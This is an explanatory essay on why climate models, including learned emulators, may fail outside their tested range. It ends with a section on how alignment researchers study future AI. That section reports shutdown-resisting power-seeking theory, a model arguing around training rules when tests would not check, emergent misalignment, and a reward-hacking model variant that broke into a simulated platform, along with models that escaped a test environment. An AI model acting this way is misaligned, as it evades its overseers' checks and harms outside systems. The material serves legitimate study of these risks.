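A physical model calculates how fast each box of air is changing from the laws of motion and energy. A learned model typically uses a rule like this instead:

next state = current state + f(current state, earlier states)

Here f is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During training, a computer changes those parameters until the predicted states, often six hours ahead, are close to the real ones. To simulate a longer period, the model takes each prediction as the input for the next step. Modellers tune a physical model by adjusting a few uncertain parameters, but training fits the whole rule in a learned model. Unless the developers add a constraint, the simulated air can gain energy without a source.

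There are three main types:

- **Pure learned models** use a neural network for the whole atmosphere and train on past weather. One example is DLESyM, from the University of Washington and the chip company NVIDIA.
- **Hybrids** keep some of the physics. Google's NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network in place of parameterisations.
- **Emulators** train on the output of a physical model and imitate it. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, imitates a US government model called SHiELD, among others.

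The first two types usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical forecasting model. Learned models therefore still depend on physical ones, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, and their training data would get worse if the physical models did.

### Why a good ten-day forecast is weak evidence

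Learned models now match leading physical models at weather forecasting. But a projection for 2100 depends on outside conditions such as greenhouse gases, and hardly at all on today's weather. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt noted in *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) that the leading learned weather models did not take such conditions as inputs, so they had no climate sensitivity.

Adding CO2 as an input would not be enough, because its effect on a single forecast is tiny. Even if all of the 4 W/m² from doubled CO2 heated the air, the air would warm by less than 0.01 K in six hours. Weather changes the temperature by several degrees in that time, so a model could ignore CO2 and still make excellent forecasts. Over decades, however, the same heating determines how much the planet warms.

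Models also have difficulty learning the effect of CO2 from the historical record, because CO2 and temperature rose together. A model can use the steady rise in CO2 as a clock and memorise when each major El Niño happened. Partly for this reason, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) excluded CO2 from the inputs in *AIMIP Phase 1*, a comparison of eight learned and hybrid models.

*Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Microsoft's Aurora model that forecasts individual air pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead but fails to preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone, although it had the inputs to learn that relationship. Its forecasts could become unreliable if emissions changed.

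Even in weather forecasting, skill can drop outside the range of the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. The model forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast them there with some skill, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

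Such failures barely affect average scores, because extreme storms are rare. Tropical cyclones of any strength occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026).

### An ocean 4 K warmer

Henn and colleagues compared eight models trained on ERA5 data, in most cases for 1979–2014. They gave each model the observed ocean temperatures for 1979–2024, and it simulated the atmosphere above.

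Most of the learned models reproduced the average climate better than a conventional physical model did, though the comparison somewhat favours them because nobody had tuned the physical model to ERA5. They also captured the atmosphere's response to El Niño. But some underestimated the warming trend, and most were too cold in 2015–2024, which was warmer than the training period.

The researchers then raised the ocean temperature everywhere by 2 K and by 4 K. Nobody can check the results against observations, but there are strong physical reasons to expect the land to warm more than the ocean.

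| Response to a warmer ocean | Models |
|---|---|
| Land warms more than the ocean, much as in the physical model | NeuralGCM (two versions), DLESyM |
| Land warms, but without the extra warming | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen |
| Land cools, and the air over the ocean warms too little | ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 |

NeuralGCM's good result suggests that built-in physics helps, but DLESyM also did well without it, so training on past weather alone does not always lead to failure. DLESyM's result is harder to interpret because the model needs ocean temperatures everywhere, including over land, where its developers fill the gaps by interpolation. The researchers raised those filled-in values too, which may have helped the land to warm. Henn and colleagues found that differences in how the models handle land values do not fully explain the results, and the cause is still unclear.

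The models' agreement about the present climate was therefore a poor predictor of their agreement about a warmer one. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) measured how much five of the models disagreed about land temperature. The variance between models was 0.73 K² in the historical simulations and 1.42 K² in those with the ocean 2 K warmer. The second figure is quite uncertain (range 0.78 to 1.70 K²), partly because it depends on which models are included.

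In a comparable set of physical models, the historical variance was 2.18 K². The learned models agree more closely partly because they all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5, so treating their agreement as a measure of confidence would count one source several times.

The researchers also chose how much the ocean warmed, so even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model could answer the main question about future warming, which is how much warming added CO2 will cause.

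### Levels of CO2 that a model has not seen

Nobody has observed a planet with four times today's CO2, but a physical model can simulate one, and an emulator can learn from the simulation. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained a version of ACE on SHiELD's simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times the CO2 level of 1997. Both models used a simple ocean that exchanges heat with the air but has no changing currents.

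The emulator was not trained on a climate with three times the CO2, but it reproduced SHiELD's climate at that level very well. Its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD. This was interpolation, because the emulator was trained on climates with two and four times the CO2.

The emulator did much worse when the CO2 was abruptly quadrupled. In the physical model, the ocean takes years to warm, which slows the warming of the air above. In the emulator, the air almost immediately took on the climate of a planet that had long since adjusted to the extra CO2. To do so, it gained heat that did not come from the sun, space or the ocean. Clark and colleagues think the emulator had mostly learned which climate goes with each level of CO2, and not how one climate turns into another.

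A small example shows why the training data allowed this. Suppose land warming depends on ocean warming (S) and CO2 (C):

land warming = a × S + b × C

Suppose also that C, in suitable units, always equals S in the training data, and that the land warms by 1.5 K for each unit increase in both. Any a and b that add up to 1.5 then fit perfectly. With a = 1.4 and b = 0.1, raising the ocean temperature by 4 K while CO2 stays the same warms the land by 5.6 K. With a = −0.1 and b = 1.6, the same change cools the land by 0.4 K. More data in which C equals S cannot show which pair is right.

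An earlier version of ACE, which learned from simulations of 1940–2020, seems to have had this problem. When researchers gave it the observed ocean warming but kept CO2 at its 1979 level, its global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. It also cooled the land when the ocean was 4 K warmer. This problem cannot be the whole explanation for such failures, because the models in the comparison by Henn and colleagues had no CO2 input and three of them still cooled the land.

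### Training on combinations that never occur

In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) largely solved the problem by generating better training data. They ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD in which the ocean warmed by 1 K a year. Every 30 days they set CO2 to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value, which was one, two or four times the 1997 level. Although no real planet would behave this way, the simulations provided training data in which sea surface temperature and CO2 no longer varied together.

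They added these simulations to the earlier types of training data and used 90 simulated years in total, fewer than for either previous version. With the ocean 4 K warmer, the new emulator's pattern of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 K. The emulator also reproduced the gradual response to quadrupled CO2.

They trained other versions to find out what had made the difference. In this case, varied training data helped more than a physical constraint. A rule that forced the emulator to conserve energy slowed its response to quadrupled CO2, but not enough to match SHiELD. With the random-CO2 data, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without the rule.

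The success involved less extrapolation than it may seem, because the ocean in the new training data warmed by up to about 5 K. A warming of 4 K was therefore within range, even if that exact combination of conditions was new. Some instability remains. For unknown reasons, the stratosphere in one of four 1,000-year simulations suddenly lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the planet then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years.

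### What an emulator inherits

An emulator can be no more accurate about a future climate than the physical model it learned from. If SHiELD's clouds respond too strongly to warming, an accurate emulator's clouds will too. An emulator of the original CESM2 would presumably have reproduced that model's excessive climate sensitivity, including the effects of the outdated cap on ice crystals, and still passed every comparison with CESM2.

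An emulator also lacks whatever its training simulations leave out. The 2024 emulator learned from simulations with fixed sea ice, so it could not learn the feedback from melting ice. A small error relative to the climate model that produced the simulations shows only that the emulator reproduces that model well. Scientists still need the measured record and past climates to judge the model itself.

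### The case for learned models

The strongest argument for emulators is that they are faster and use less energy. Clark and colleagues report that their emulator simulates about 1,500 years per day, against 11.4 for SHiELD, and uses 11.2 watt-hours per simulated year instead of 8,250. Training took about 50 hours and 280 kilowatt-hours. Producing the 150 years of SHiELD output used for training and validation brought the total to roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours, enough for SHiELD to simulate about 180 years, which the emulator can do in about three hours.

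This makes it practical to run very large ensembles. A physical modelling centre may be able to run only five simulations of a scenario, which is too few to estimate the chance of a once-in-500-years heatwave. For now, though, learned models may understate such risks. Landsberg and colleagues found that the threshold for the hottest 1% of monthly land temperatures was more than 1 K lower in the learned models than in the physical ones. The historical record lay between the two groups. The learned models varied too little, but the physical models were further off, varying too much.

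The emulator is faster partly because it calculates less. It has 8 layers of air where SHiELD has 79, and it takes six-hour steps. Beucler and colleagues compared learned and physical models running on similar chips and found that most of the learned models' apparent advantage disappeared after accounting for the length of the time step. A user who needs only temperature and rainfall still benefits, because they don't need the calculations the emulator skips.

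Development has also been fast. Clark's group described the failure with quadrupled CO2 in December 2024 and had a working solution by June 2026. Researchers have joined ACE to a learned model of the full-depth ocean, and the combined emulator simulates centuries and generates its own El Niños. The researchers have not yet shown that the emulator responds correctly to rising CO2.

### What physical laws add

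A different approach is to use learned formulas only where their inputs will stay in a familiar range. The Climate Modeling Alliance, a group that builds a hybrid model, does this for snow. How snow settles and reflects light depends on local conditions such as temperature and humidity. Today's mountains and plains, from the tropics to the poles, probably already include most of the conditions that will affect snow in a warmer world, even though the future climate as a whole will be new. The group uses physical equations for radiation, because CO2 levels will leave the observed range.

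Kelp and colleagues are sceptical of building physical constraints into large learned models. They argue that scientists know only some of the relevant relationships, and that imposing those has not consistently improved accuracy or stability. They prefer to check a model's outputs and internal workings against physical laws after training. The energy rule in Clark's experiments partly supports their view. Conservation of energy rules out air that heats up without a source of heat, but it does not determine how clouds respond to warming, so a model can obey it and still have the wrong λ.

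Physical models have a similar weakness, because their cloud formulas are partly fitted to today's climate. This is a large part of why their climate sensitivities differ so widely. But physical models consistently show the land warming more than the ocean, while three of the eight learned models showed the land cooling. Known physical laws keep physical models from making some large errors in a new climate but leave the size of the warming uncertain.

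Learning the remaining formulas from data may not reduce that uncertainty. Schmidt predicted in 2024 that CMIP7 models with learned components would have about the same spread in climate sensitivity as the others, because observations of the present climate alone cannot determine how clouds will respond to warming.

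## What justifies trusting a model outside the range where it was tested

A climate model can match every observation of today's climate and still be wrong about 2100. Models of groundwater and buried waste have a similar problem. Drawing mainly on those models, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove a model of a natural system correct, however well it has performed.

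### Why nobody can verify a model of the Earth

Verifying a model means showing that it is true, while validating it, in the strict sense, means showing only that it has no detectable flaws or internal contradictions. Government agencies used "validation" to mean much more. The US Department of Energy defined it as determining that a model reflects how the real world behaves. At the time, researchers were using models to assess a proposed nuclear waste storage site under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

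Oreskes and colleagues argue that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Their example is a writer who says that if it rains, they will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but the writer goes out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete rather than false, because it left out other events that could change the plan. Models of natural systems are open in the same way because they depend on quantities measured in only a few places, processes smaller than the grid, and assumptions built into the measurements.

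If such a model disagrees with observations, something is wrong, though it may be hard to tell what. Agreement does not show that the model is right, because several different models can give the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel without anyone noticing.

Holding back part of the data does not solve the problem. Some hydrologists recommended tuning a model on one part of the record and checking it against the rest. The check usually failed, so modellers adjusted the model again, and the rest of the record became tuning data too.

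A model that passes every test may still fail later. An input error too small to notice over a few decades can matter over centuries, and the system being modelled can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared old groundwater predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and modellers had calibrated several of them on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

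Climate models have predicted global temperature better than groundwater models have predicted groundwater. Of 17 old climate projections, 14 got the warming about right for the forcing. A likely reason is that global temperature depends mostly on one energy budget, while groundwater depends on the details of rock that nobody has drilled.

Oreskes and colleagues held that a match with observations can *confirm* a model, which means making it more probable without proving it. Many varied observations, they argued, confirm a model better than a few similar ones. But they saw models mainly as guides to further study, for instance in finding out which measurements are most needed.

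### Good enough for what?

It is not obvious what a match with observations confirms, because scientists already know that every climate model is partly false. Real clouds, for example, are not the average plumes that models use to represent them. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, warns that people who think tests have confirmed the whole model may trust results that the tests had no bearing on. Parker would instead test whether the model is good enough for a stated purpose, a view called *adequacy for purpose*.

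Under the definition most relevant here, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. The required likelihood of success depends partly on what is at stake.

One group might use a global model with boxes 100 km wide and a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.8 K to project global average warming by 2090 in a given scenario, to within 1 °C. The answer depends mainly on the planet's energy balance, which the model represents with well-tested physics except for the clouds. Its TCR agrees with estimates from recent warming, and researchers can check its long-run sensitivity against the last ice age. The model is probably adequate for this purpose.

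A second group wants to predict the change in summer rainfall in one Alpine valley to within 10%. The model uses a single average height for the valley and the peaks around it, so it cannot simulate air that rises over one ridge and arrives dry on the other side. It also has to use a parameterisation to estimate the rain from individual storms. Local rainfall varies so much from year to year that matching the past trend would be only weak evidence that the model is reliable. The model is inadequate for this purpose, and its success with global temperature is not evidence that it can predict the valley's rainfall.

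The second group could add local detail to the global model's results, which is called downscaling. Parker's *Climate Science* describes two ways to do this. Researchers can run a finer regional model that uses the global model's results at its edges, or they can apply past statistical relations between conditions in the large box and local weather. Either might make the same global model adequate for the valley. But a regional model cannot correct a storm track that the global model has put in the wrong place, and the statistical relations may not hold in a warmer climate.

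Nobody can test either projection directly in time to use it, and at most one emissions scenario will come about. Trust in a projection therefore has to rest on indirect tests and on knowledge of how the model is built. Sometimes knowing how it is built is enough to settle the question, since a model whose ocean has no currents cannot show how currents will change. Indirect tests take more judgment, because evaluators must allow for differences between the test and the intended use. A large error in one part of a model may be harmless if another part reliably offsets it, but the two errors might stop cancelling in a new climate.

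The CMIP6 models that simulated too much warming show why it matters what a model is used for. They performed well on average across many variables, but *Climate Science* suggests that this average hid their poor performance on warming. Scientists then gave some of them less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do this for some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) treats that decision as an example of judging whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

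The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding for climate models, because evaluators usually cannot tell whether a model will predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. He would ask instead whether the model's results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that there is no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that there is better evidence that climate models are adequate for it. When evaluators cannot judge a model for a hard purpose, they can look for an easier one that is still of interest.

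This reply preserves the view but makes the projections less useful to the people who need them. An engineer who wanted the probability of a flood learns only that the flood is possible. That can still be useful. In one approach, researchers use a weather model to repeat a familiar storm with the warmer sea of a future climate. If the new storm brings 40% more rain, planners can work out how much further the flood would have spread, even without an estimate of how likely the storm is.

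Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbe research to argue that adequacy for purpose may be a poor tool for evaluation when one group produces data and another uses them. Climate science has a similar division of labour. A hydrologist can download rainfall data from the CMIP archive without speaking to the modellers, who cannot have checked their model for every possible use.

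### What a good fit needs added to it

Climate scientists most often evaluate a model by measuring how well its results fit observations and agree with other models. Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, argue that neither measurement shows what the fit implies for a projection. Knutti had earlier reported that, across models, simulated present-day temperature correlates only weakly with projected warming. A model that simulates today's temperatures realistically may therefore respond unrealistically to CO2.

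Baumberger and colleagues add a third consideration, support from background knowledge, and want modellers to state it explicitly. Together, the three considerations support the case that a model is adequate for long-term projections, but they do not guarantee it. Further information can strengthen the case.

For global temperature, the case might go like this:

1. The model matches the warming observed since 1970.
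2. The processes behind that warming will still dominate when the planet is 3 °C warmer.
3. The model matches the record because it represents those processes well, and not because its errors cancel.
4. No process that is missing from the model will become important.

Only the first step depends on how well the model fits observations. The second rests on physics, such as the absorption of heat by CO2, and on evidence from past climates. The third failed for the original CESM2, which matched twentieth-century warming even though its climate sensitivity was much too high. The fourth is reasonable for global temperature in this century but less so for later centuries, when melting ice sheets could matter much more.

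The learned models show what can happen without the later steps. Most reproduced the average climate well, but three of the eight simulated cooler land when the ocean warmed. The models' fit to the past alone gave little reason to expect the other five to do better.

### Small errors in the equations

Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that even a well-supported model can produce detailed probabilities. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues attribute the problem to *structural model error*, a difference between the model's equations and the way the real system behaves. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow. Forecasters with a perfect model can deal with this by running it from many slightly different starting states and reporting probabilities, but this method fails if the equations are slightly wrong, because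 every run has the same fault.

The logistic equation, which Frigg and colleagues also use, is simple enough to show the effect:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Suppose that r is 3.99 in reality and 4 in the model, a difference of 0.25%. Forecasters know only that x starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001, so they run the model from many points in that range. After six steps all the runs lie between 0.31 and 0.33, but the real value is about 0.49. More runs would not correct the error, because they would all use the same wrong value of r.

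Climate projections concern statistics, which can be less fragile than exact sequences. After the first few steps, x always lies between 0 and 1 in the model and between about 0.01 and 0.9975 in reality, nearly the same range. But a small change in the equation can transform the statistics. Raising r from 3.82 to 3.83, for example, makes values that wandered irregularly settle into a repeating cycle of three numbers.

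Supporters of the argument call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos theory. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and various co-authors reject it. They argue that the mathematics and an example built on one simple formula show only that some small changes to a model's equations can transform its behaviour, not that a typical small error will. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that these criticisms fail. But they claim only that structural error limits probability forecasts if the model is structurally unstable, meaning that small changes to its equations can change the kind of behaviour it produces.

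Weather forecasting partly supports Winsberg's side, since forecasters issue useful probabilities even though their models have structural errors. But they can correct those probabilities against an archive of outcomes, which nobody can do for the 2009 projection of London's summer rainfall in 2080. That projection's probability of 0.5 depends on many small-scale processes, so the sceptical case against it is strong. The sceptical case is weaker for global temperature, because simple energy-balance calculations, which leave out chaotic weather, give answers similar to those of the full models.

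In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith use "model land" to mean the world inside the simulations. They argue that decisions are more robust when people base them on a best estimate of the real quantity instead of an "optimal" figure from an imperfect model.

The IPCC makes a rough allowance for errors that climate models share. By default, it takes the range covering the central 90% of model results and calls it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. In 2013 this gave a likely range of 1.4–3.1 °C of further warming by the end of the century in a moderately high emissions scenario. The size of the allowance is a judgment, and *Climate Science* points out that the IPCC could equally have lowered the probability by two categories instead of one.

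### Understanding as a reason for trust

Scientists have more reason to trust a projection if they understand why the model produces it. For Manabe, understanding meant "getting the essence of the mechanism". Understanding gets harder as models improve, because a more complete model has more processes acting at once. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker call this the "dilemma of growth" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*.

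In *The Gap Between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held argued that climate scientists should build a series of models, from simple to complex, and study each level for its own sake. He compared this with biology, where researchers learn about humans partly by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice, which are simpler than humans but share many of the same biological mechanisms. Held's reason for using models was that climate scientists have no simpler Earths to study.

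The energy balance equation, with its single temperature, could be the lowest level in a hierarchy of climate models. Manabe and Wetherald's column of air adds height. A global atmosphere of dry air adds winds, and a planet covered by ocean adds clouds and rain without the complication of continents. The full climate models are at the top. Because each level adds only a few processes, researchers who see a result change from one level to the next know where to look for the cause.

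Reproducing a result in a simpler model helps outside the tested range because it shows what the result depends on. The cooling of the stratosphere appears in both the single-column model and the full models, and Cohen and colleagues derived its size from the way CO2, ozone and water vapour radiate. Scientists can check whether those properties will still matter in the same way at higher levels of CO2. They can't make that check for a change in rainfall that appears in one complex model and that nobody can reproduce in a simpler one.

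Simple models can also mislead. The one used in the failed constraint based on year-to-year temperature fluctuations did so because it left out the deep ocean. Gramelsberger and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of models is most useful if scientists can understand a full model as a set of separate parts. They add that these parts are hard to separate because modellers adjust them to work together.

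Lenhard suggests that modellers gain a "pragmatic" understanding, a feel for how adjusting a model changes its behaviour. This helps them build models, but it is a weaker reason to trust a projection, because they develop much of this feel by comparing simulations with data they already have.

### Where the effort should go

Climate scientists disagree about what work would most improve projections. In *The Scientific Challenge of Understanding and Estimating Climate Change* (2019), Tim Palmer and Bjorn Stevens called for a large international effort to build much finer global models. A model with grid boxes a few kilometres wide or less can simulate large storm clouds directly instead of representing them as imaginary plumes. That would remove a major source of structural error in simulated rainfall.

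Shrinking a climate model's grid boxes from 100 km wide to 1 km would take about a million times as much computation, because the model would need 10,000 times as many columns and time steps a hundredth as long. A centre that used such a model could run far fewer simulations, and would learn less about internal variability. Low clouds over the ocean would also remain a problem, because the simulations that capture their turbulence have grid points about 10 metres apart. Finer models would therefore probably improve projections of storms and rain sooner than estimates of climate sensitivity.

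Held's argument suggests giving higher priority to theory and simpler models. A higher-resolution model may match observations better without anyone knowing why, as happened with simulations of sea level in the tropical Pacific. Theory and simpler models could help explain the improvement, which would give scientists a better basis for judging whether it will hold in a warmer climate.

Stevens later wrote *The Other Climate Crisis* (2025) with Tiffany Shaw, a co-author of the review of 27 observed and simulated trends. They credit the field's standard approach with predicting global warming, but argue that its mismatches with regional changes are accumulating and that climate scientists should confront them. Their argument is compatible with both of the other proposals. Researchers could use a finer model to see whether the mismatch in the tropical Pacific disappears, and simpler models to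 find out why.

There appear to be no usable figures on how the field's people or money are split between theory, simulation and observation. The split would be hard to measure because one researcher may derive an equation, run a model and analyse satellite data in the same project. The split by money would also differ from the split by staff, because satellites are expensive and theorists need little equipment.

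Most modelling groups are in rich northern countries, and *Climate Science* notes that groups often prioritise accurate predictions for their own region. Poorer countries are therefore likely to get less reliable projections of their own climate, even from models that are adequate for global temperature.

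## How alignment researchers study AI systems that do not exist yet

Climate scientists can observe the planet whose future they project, but some of the AI systems that concern alignment researchers do not exist yet. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared the problem to looking for a cure for a disease that has not appeared. Nobody can collect data on such a disease or try a drug on a patient. Scientists normally test claims against evidence, and engineers build something, see how it fails and try again. Neither approach works directly on a future AI system, and if that system turned out to be dangerous, its developers might get only one attempt.

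Researchers cannot test the step from today's models to future ones, so experiments lose some of their usual advantage over other sources of knowledge, such as mathematical arguments. Shimi still wanted researchers to use experiments, along with every other source they could find, and to spell out how each one is supposed to produce knowledge. Otherwise, experimenters dismiss theory as vague, theorists dismiss experiments for relying on current technology, and neither side examines its own assumptions.

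Since 2021, AI agents have begun to work alone for a day or more, and several have broken into real computer systems, so researchers can now compare a few predictions with outcomes.

### Theory about goals nobody has chosen yet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things help with almost any goal. Extra computing power would help a system whose goal is to cure a disease, earn money or prove a theorem. So would staying on, because the system cannot pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. It might therefore resist being switched off even if its developers never gave it a goal of surviving.

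Alex Turner and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. An optimal agent takes the actions that bring the most reward. Since nobody knows which goal a future system will have, the theorems cover every way of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one final state, in which it is switched off. Going right keeps it running and lets it choose among three other final states. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four states. The agent goes right whenever the 4 is on the right, which happens in 18 of the 24 cases, or 75%. With 99 final states on the right, it would go right in 99% of cases. The theorems extend this to more complicated environments with similar symmetries.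 For any goal in these environments, most ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour keeping options open.

Some goals do not lead to this behaviour, and the theorems do not measure how likely it is in practice, because they count goals and developers do not pick goals at random. If training reliably put the highest reward on the left, the agent would accept being switched off every time and the theorems would still be true. Shimi suggested challenging the argument on this point. Training might aim precisely at the rare safe goals, or only small variations on the intended goal might be realistic. The theorems also assume an agent that chooses perfectly, while a trained neural network makes mistakes and may not have a fixed goal. Manabe and Wetherald could put the measured absorption of CO2 into their theory, but nobody has a comparable measurement of which goals training produces.

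Bostrom also argued that competence and goals are largely independent, so a system could understand exactly what people want and still not act on it. This counters the reassuring argument that a clever enough system would behave well because it would know what we meant, but it does not show that such a system would behave badly.

A third argument, Goodhart's law, is easier to check on current models. Under this law, a measure that normally tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it hard. Shimi gives the example of a person who puts on running shoes only to run. If that person tries to maximise how many times they put the shoes on, they will spend the day changing shoes.

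AI developers see something similar in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised a rule and then argued its way around it in roughly 2–3% of training episodes. In 42% of these, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check for it. The theory predicted this kind of failure, but not how often it would happen.

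### Models that researchers deliberately make worse

Theory cannot show what a particular kind of training does to a neural network, so researchers also build stand-in systems. An early example addressed how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, stand in for the human supervisor, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on its answers. GPT-4 did not simply copy the small model's mistakes. When the training method also encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

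This *weak-to-strong generalisation* worked less well on the kind of training that makes chatbots helpful. The researchers also warned that a future system might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the work in 2024, and both models are now long out of date. Many later stand-ins instead test whether a narrow flaw in training can spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere.

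In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It disappeared when they changed the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was just as bad. The model had apparently learned something from the deception in the first set of examples, not just from the code.

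Few developers would train a product on deliberately insecure code, so it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. A more likely flaw is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic trained a variant of its model Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then tested whether the variant would attack an outside organisation.

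The researchers based the test on a real event in July 2026, when models from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's simplified simulation, each model received a security exercise that it could not complete honestly, and its instructions ruled out winning through an unrelated weakness. The model could get the answer only by breaking into a simulated Hugging Face, and it could find notes from other agents explaining how. The researchers kept the steps easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness to break in, not on its skill.

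The variant attacked in 38% of runs (error range about 26–52%). Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never attacked. The variant's extra training is the likely cause, since it is the main difference between the variant and the ordinary Opus 4.8.

This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but much weaker evidence about how often it will, because the researchers deliberately encouraged reward hacking and ordinary training produces less of it. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its production models cross boundaries more often than others, but has not confirmed this. The eight zeros are not very reassuring, since all eight models took severely harmful actions in another of Anthropic's simulations.

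### Extending a trend

Stand-ins show what might go wrong, but developers also want to know when, and for that they extend trends from smaller models to larger ones. The best-established trends concern *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If p were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Lower is better. A standard scaling law is:

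L = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the level that the loss cannot fall below, however much computation is used. Researchers estimate E, A and α from smaller models.

Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is 1 and α is 0.05. Ten times as much computation reduces that part by 0.11, to 0.89, and another tenfold increase reduces it by 0.10, to 0.79. So if developers increase computation at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

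It has recently done the opposite. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The evaluation group METR analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At these rates, the loss now falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than it did in the previous four years.

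A scaling law describes what happens when developers add computation to a given method, so it can fail when the method changes. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This could explain why the loss began to fall faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If gw is right, the loss really did fall quickly, but the pace should ease once the backlog of research runs out, and a straight line through the 2026 models would predict too much progress.

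The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the scores.

Researchers could learn little about alignment from even an accurate forecast of the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Because that second stage teaches a model, among other things, to be helpful and honest, most of what alignment researchers want to predict depends on it.

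Loss is also only loosely related to abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, during years when the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

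Trends from small models can also mislead because some improvements to training bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small models and become valuable only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient at a large one. A developer who tested it only at the small scale might discard it.

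In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues tried to extrapolate behaviour directly. A model may behave well in a test with a thousand prompts and still do something dangerous once users have sent it millions. For each test prompt, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond in a particular harmful way. They could do this even for very unlikely responses, because a language model assigns a probability to any text it might produce. They then looked only at the riskiest prompts.

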